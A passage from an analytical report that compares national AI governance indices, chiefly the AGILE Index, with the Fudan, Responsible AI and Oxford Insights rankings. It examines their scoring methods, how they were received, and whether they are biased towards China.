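South Korea's Basic Act took effect in January 2026, so the country's score on the main legislation indicator would rise from 50 to 100. Japan's score would probably rise by the same amount. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for companies, but under the team's rules it would still score as high as the EU's AI Act.

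China amended its Cybersecurity Law with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendment, described in *Who Governs the Machine?*, added provisions on AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments. It may well be the most important change in Chinese AI law since the 2023 rules on generative AI, but it would probably not raise China's score for comprehensive legislation, because the team normally excludes general cybersecurity laws from that indicator.

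## How has the index been received, and do other rankings agree?

The 2025 edition seems to have drawn less press coverage than the first, even though China moved up to first place. There is little sign that governments use its scores, and there is very little independent criticism of its method.

The first edition got more attention. In February 2024, Asia News Network republished a China Daily story about it under the headline *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024). The story put the American score at "slightly above 70" and China's at 68.5. The American score was 72.3, so the gap looked smaller than it was. The story did mention a Chinese weakness in data centres, where China had only 2.5% of the total and ranked ninth of 14 countries. WAM, the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, summarized the China Daily report. The radio station Dubai Eye 103.8 and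 the business site Zawya both ran the summary as *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, although China had come second.

Researchers have taken some notice of the 2025 edition. Prabhakar and colleagues list it among their references. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, review six other AI indices, including those of Stanford, Tortoise Media and the OECD, but not the AGILE Index. The two fullest outside discussions are probably an article on the World Economic Forum's website and a report from Fudan University in Shanghai.

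### The World Economic Forum article

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*, from October 2025, is favorable to the index, but it gives only its author's views and is not an endorsement by the Forum. The author sees the index as mainly useful for showing gaps rather than ranking countries, which is sensible, but several of the author's specific claims don't match the index.

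One claim is that Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea are top performers because they have adopted regulatory sandboxes and "ethics-by-design frameworks". The 2025 edition of the index dropped its sandbox indicator, so sandboxes could not have raised any country's score directly. The closest match for ethics by design is probably the new indicator on whether a country's AI strategy has an ethical component, which a country can satisfy with text in a document alone.

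The author also writes that high-income countries lead middle-income ones by more than 40 percentage points in "regulatory implementation capacity", and attributes the figure to the index's "institutional dimension". The index has no dimension with that name, and the two groups are only 20 points apart on the governance instruments pillar as a whole. One of that pillar's seven dimensions could still have a 40-point gap if the gaps on the other six averaged about 17 points.

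The author doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. One guess is that it compares the shares of countries with a comprehensive AI law. If the sample is the one listed earlier, 28 of the 40 countries are high-income, and Zeng's team credits 14 of them, or half, with applying the EU's AI Act. Few if any of the other 12 countries had a comprehensive law in force. The resulting gap of roughly 50 percentage points would fit the claim, but it wouldn't measure countries' capacity to implement such a law.

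Third, the author claims that countries that publish information on their AI governance score markedly higher, and takes this as evidence that transparency drives progress. This reasoning is partly circular, because Zeng's team answers most of the questions about governance instruments from public documents. A country that assesses AI systems under an unpublished procedure would probably get no credit for it, and publishing the procedure would raise its score even if nothing else changed.

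### Fudan University's index

In July 2026, Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (Global AI Governance Index), which is almost certainly the index that China Daily covered that month. The Fudan team compares the AGILE Index to a diagnostic tool for measuring how mature a country's governance is. The team also argues that earlier indices looked at inclusion within countries and neglected aid to poorer countries and the cost of access, which comes close to criticizing the AGILE Index.

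The new index has 37 indicators. Like the AGILE Index, it covers 40 economies and averages four equally weighted pillars. Its pillars are capability, responsibility, shared benefit and sustainability. Shared benefit includes the supply of open models, the languages that models support, the cost of running them, and finance for digital infrastructure in the Global South. Sustainability includes renewable energy, but also AI investment, patents and public trust in AI.

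The Fudan team ranks the United States first with 77.5 points, China second with 71.4 and France third with 57.6. The United States leads because of its capability score of 95.9. China is ahead on shared benefit, by 75.1 to 60.4, and almost level on responsibility, at 78.0 against 77.2. Without the capability pillar, the United States would average 71.4 and China roughly 69 to 72. China's average is an estimate because the team doesn't give its exact capability score, but describes it as slightly lower than its responsibility score.

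The AGILE Index also devotes a quarter of its total to AI development, so including that pillar can't by itself explain why the two indices disagree. The difference in scaling might. On each indicator, Fudan gives the top country 100, the bottom country 0 and the others a score in proportion. With the 2024 AGILE data on large AI systems, this would give the United States 100 for its 255 systems and China 17 for its 44. Zeng's method gave China 65. Fudan reduces the effect by first taking logarithms for 16 indicators, including its own count of advanced models, but not for supercomputers, data centres or patents, where a country that is far ahead keeps its full lead.

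Another likely cause is the weight given to AI incidents, which make up 12.5% of the AGILE total but only 4.2% of Fudan's. The United States has the most to gain from the lower weight because it accounts for more than a quarter of recorded incidents. If China scored 40 points higher than the United States on this indicator, the change in weight alone would shift the gap between their totals by 3.3 points in America's favor.

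The choice of patent data matters too. China is far ahead in the generative AI patents that Zeng and colleagues report, but it is not first in the OECD data on AI patents that Fudan uses. Because Fudan counts patents and investment under sustainability, the size of a country's AI industry affects two of Fudan's four pillars.

Fudan relies mostly on national totals, while the AGILE Index often averages totals with figures per person or relative to GDP. Fudan's use of totals helps explain why the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else in its ranking. It may also explain why Fudan gives India 48.0, well above the average of 39.3, while Zeng's team places India among the countries that are weak in all four pillars. It can't explain why the United States leads China, because totals probably favor China, which has a much larger population.

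Fudan ranks China first on 12 of the 37 indicators, but its figures for two of these, the volume of data and the number of connected devices, are rough estimates derived from regional totals.

### Two indices built on other ideas

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* is based on human rights. It covers 135 countries and does not count research output, investement or computing power. Government policy makes up 60% of the score, general conditions such as the rule of law, labour rights and access to public information 30%, and the work of civil society groups 10%. The policy part covers whether a framework exists and whether there is evidence of action. The researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a country had a framework.

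Norway ranks first with 75.3 points, the United Kingdom seventh with 67.3, the United States 27th with 53.3 and China 42nd with 43.6. This index omits five countries that are probably in the AGILE sample: Denmark, Finland, Russia, Sweden and Türkiye. Among the 35 countries that both indices cover, the United States would rank 19th and China 26th.

China and the United States are almost level on government policy, at 50.9 and 51.1. Most of the ten-point gap between their totals comes from general conditions, where China scores 48.5 and the United States 73.0.

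The index also cuts a country's score if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights, such as social scoring or certain kinds of biometric surveillance. The researchers found such evidence in 35 countries, including China and the United States. The published scores imply a cut of about 10% for China and 7% for the United States. The Netherlands also lost about 10%, and would otherwise have ranked first. The researchers acknowledge that this penalty may be unfair to open countries, because misuse is easier to document where journalists and campaigners can investigate it.

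Ireland and Singapore show how much a country's rank depends on what is measured. Ireland comes third in this ranking, but Zeng's team uses it as an example of a country whose AI development is ahead of its governance. Singapore comes 40th, although it is one of the AGILE Index's "All-round Leaders". It scores 36.8 on government policy but only 3.3 on civil society, which the AGILE Index doesn't measure.

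The Government AI Readiness Index 2025 from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, uses 69 indicators to assess how far the governments of 195 countries can use AI to benefit the public (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). The United States ranks first, followed by France and the United Kingdom, with Singapore seventh and China eighth. China's main weakness is the use of AI and digital services in government, where it scores 49.0, compared with 92.9 for the United States. On the index's governance pillar, however, China scores 91.1 and the United States 82.5.

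China rose 15 places from 23rd in the previous edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, but Oxford Insights changed both the index's central question and its indicators for 2025, so the rise is as hard to interpret as China's move to the top of the AGILE Index. The first version of the 2025 results contained errors. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported China sixth and South Korea eighth. In the corrected version of January 2026, China is eighth and South Korea fifth.

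The three other indices all put the United States ahead of China overall, but the picture changes in the part of each that comes closest to AI governance:

| Index | US rank | China rank | Closest part | US score | China score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | 1 | 2 | Responsibility | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* | 27 | 42 | Government policy | 51.1 | 50.9 |
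| Iida and colleagues | 1 | 8 | Governance | 82.5 | 91.1 |

China is level or ahead in all three. The three are not fully independent, because Fudan uses Oxford Insights' governance score as one of its seven indicators of responsibility. Still, Zeng's team is not alone in giving China a high score on AI governance. The indices differ mainly in what else they include in their totals, and none of the other three ranks China first overall.

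### Is the index biased towards China?

Two Chinese teams have ranked the United States first, which weakens the suspicion that state-funded Chinese institutes would want China to win. The AGILE team did so in 2024, and again in its safety index in February 2025, with China third. Fudan's researchers did so even though they give a quarter of the total score to a pillar that China leads and write that their framework closely matches China's ideas on global AI governance.

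Governments also often fund indexes in this field. British and Canadian public bodies helped pay for the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, which ranks the United Kingdom seventh and Canada 25th.

The data offer little support for the suspicion either. More than half of the AGILE Index's indicators come from outside organizations, many of them international or Western. Some of these sources probably understate China's position. Counts of code on GitHub and learners on Coursera, for example, leave out much of the activity on Chinese platforms. Iida and colleagues think their own ranking places China too low for similar reasons, including limited public information about what its government does. Other data, such as China's PISA results, overstate its position.

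Zeng's team has more discretion over the 12 indicators it scores itself from public documents. The team's apparent mistakes on AI laws favor Norway as well as China.

The choice of what to measure is a more serious problem. The AGILE Index has no indicator for governments' own harmful uses of AI, and it gives civil liberties very little weight. Its closest measure of civil liberties is the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, one of whose six parts covers political participation and free expression. If all six parts count equally toward one indicator, that part makes up about 0.7% of the total score.

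Adding a fifth pillar to the index, equal to the others and containing the general conditions from the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, would help the United States relative to China. China would stay ahead only if its present lead were more than about six points. A penalty for state misuse of AI would make less difference because it would lower both countries' scores.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng's team cites in support of every dimension of the index, says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. By that standard, leaving out state use of AI is a large omission. One could argue that civil liberties belong in a different index. Fudan's researchers make a related point about existing rankings, which they think partly reflect the outlook of rich countries because they emphasize technical and economic strength. Nothing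 in the published material shows that Zeng's team left out state use of AI to help China, but China very probably benefits from the broader neglect of civil liberties.
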